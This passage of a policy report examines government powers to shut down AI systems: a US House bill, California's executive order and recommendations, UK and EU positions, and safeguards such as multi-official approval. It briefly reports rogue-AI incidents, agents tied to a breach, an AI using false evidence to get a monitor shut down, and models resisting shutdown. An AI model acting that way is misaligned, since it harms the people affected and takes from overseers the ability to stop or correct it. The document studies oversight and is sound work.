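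The bill does not let officials enter a building and shut a system down themselves, or order a utility to disconnect the building. If a company resisted, the government would have to go to court, as Colgan and colleagues expect it would under the present system. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The criticism applies only partly to this bill, which requires companies to maintain working controls. But that requirement covers only the gateway and the software behind it, so the bill would not help if those controls belonged to someone else or had failed.

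Neither H.R. 9917 nor the Senate proposal, S. 5417, appears to have advanced by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills not passed by then lapse.

### California

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. A successor bill, SB 53, came before a committee in 2025. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that version would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but not to have that ability.

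Newsom returned to the stronger idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026). In it, he asked how companies and the state could ensure that someone can shut down a dangerous model before it does more harm. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill after a series of incidents with rogue AI.

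Five days later, Newsom named four advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists an emergency shutoff for frontier models and independent inspectors working inside the companies among the proposals they would consider. Goldman said that whether anyone can reliably shut down a model is one of the hardest questions in AI safety governance.

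California's Government Operations Agency published the resulting recommendations on 18 November, after consulting the four advisers and the Office of Emergency Services. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models. The state would also set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and it could cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

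Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story, reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system, so the company would have the first chance to act. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut those systems down. A demonstration is much better evidence than a written policy if it includes stopping work that runs outside the main service.

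The House bill gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident after learning of it. The recommendations would shorten this to 48 hours. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a 15-day limit would have expired on 4 August and a 48-hour limit on 22 July. OpenAI disclosed the breach within days anyway, but a slower company could meet the 15-day deadline and still leave officials unaware of an incident, and so unable to order a shutdown, for two weeks.

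None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, wants Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using existing powers.

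### Britain and the European Union

Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords asked the British government for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office's stated reason was that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*.

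That is clearly true of AI in general. Many of the models people use in Britain run in other countries, where British officials can't switch them off themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also found the decision understandable. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) summarises his view that one country's switch would be largely ineffective without cooperation from AI providers and across the whole infrastructure. In mid-September, Parliament had yet to vote on the proposal.

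The objection is weaker against a power narrower than turning off AI, such as letting a British minister order a data center in Slough to stop one customer's servers, or order a company to stop serving British users. This power would not reach copies abroad, but no national power does, and the incidents of 2026 mostly involved systems whose operators were easy to find. Kelly's article raises a separate concern, that a kill switch would leave British firms as dependent on foreign technology as before.

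Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require companies to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). This power is mainly a gateway measure because it concerns the EU market. A company could withdraw a model from the EU's 27 countries and keep running every instance for customers elsewhere.

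### Should a government have this power?

Supporters of the House bill say it would fill a gap in federal law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law guarantees that the largest companies can stop their systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to a car's brakes, which let people drive fast, and expects developers with good controls to win customers in riskier markets. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability.

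Beall's argument and the poll support making companies able to stop their systems, but they don't show that a government should be able to order a shutdown. A better argument for letting governments do so builds on Michael Vermeer's point that companies have incentives not to use a switch. Much of the damage from a runaway agent falls on people outside the company, and a government that orders a shutdown doesn't lose the company's customers. But a government may also hesitate if it thinks a shutdown would help a rival country.

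The June order is another argument for such a power. If governments will act in an emergency anyway, a statute that requires them to consult, explain themselves to Congress and answer to a court is safer than an improvised order.

This power could still be abused. Under the House bill, the same department would decide that an incident had happened, issue the order and hear the first appeal. An administration in a dispute with an AI company could use a minor loss of control as a pretext, and the company would have to comply while it appealed. The company would also need the technical means to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as a risk for breaking the law or the company's terms of service. The Secretary could order a suspension only after an incident, but the mechanism would already exist if a government wanted to use it to silence a critic.

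An honest mistake could do as much harm as deliberate abuse. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that businesses are concerned about continuity if the department orders a shutdown. A hospital that relies on a model can't wait five days for the Secretary to reconsider. The graduated measures help because an official who is unsure can start with a milder one.

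The case for a narrow public power seems stronger than the case for none, mainly because the June order shows that the lack of such a power does not ensure restraint. A good statute would define loss of control more tightly and have a judge review any order within a day or two, with the order staying in force in the meantime.

### Protecting the power to stop

Anyone who can shut down a model used by millions of people is an attractive target. Criminals could threaten to stop a service unless its owner paid, and a hostile state could stop the models that defend a country's networks. An AI system might also use false evidence to get a rival or a monitoring system shut down. Semafor raises the opposite danger, that capable models may resist a shutdown or interfere with the switch.

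The House bill requires a company to confirm that it has obeyed an order, but doesn't provide a way to check that the order is genuine. A company that receives an urgent message in the Secretary's name would need to verify it, for example by checking a digital signature or calling a number agreed beforehand. Otherwise it would have to choose between obeying a possible forgery and delaying a real order.

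The most familiar published safeguard is to require several people to approve an order, and Petrie proposes a version of it for chip licences. Under the House bill, the Secretary only has to consult two other officials and doesn't need their agreement.

Requiring a group to approve a shutdown slows it down. For example, suppose there are five officials, each with an 80% chance of being reachable within 15 minutes and a 1% chance that an intruder controls their account. Assume these chances are independent and every official who is reached approves.

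| Approvals needed out of five | Chance of a genuine order within 15 minutes | Chance that an intruder can issue one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 1 in 1,020 |
| 3 | 94.2% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 1 in 10 billion |

Requiring two or three of the five officials to approve a shutdown gives most of the protection and slows it only slightly. Requiring all five would usually prevent a fast shutdown, and would let a single official block the order by being asleep, frightened or deceived.

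The last column is too optimistic if the officials share a login system. It also doesn't cover deception, because five honest officials who read the same false report may all approve a needless shutdown or all refuse a necessary one.
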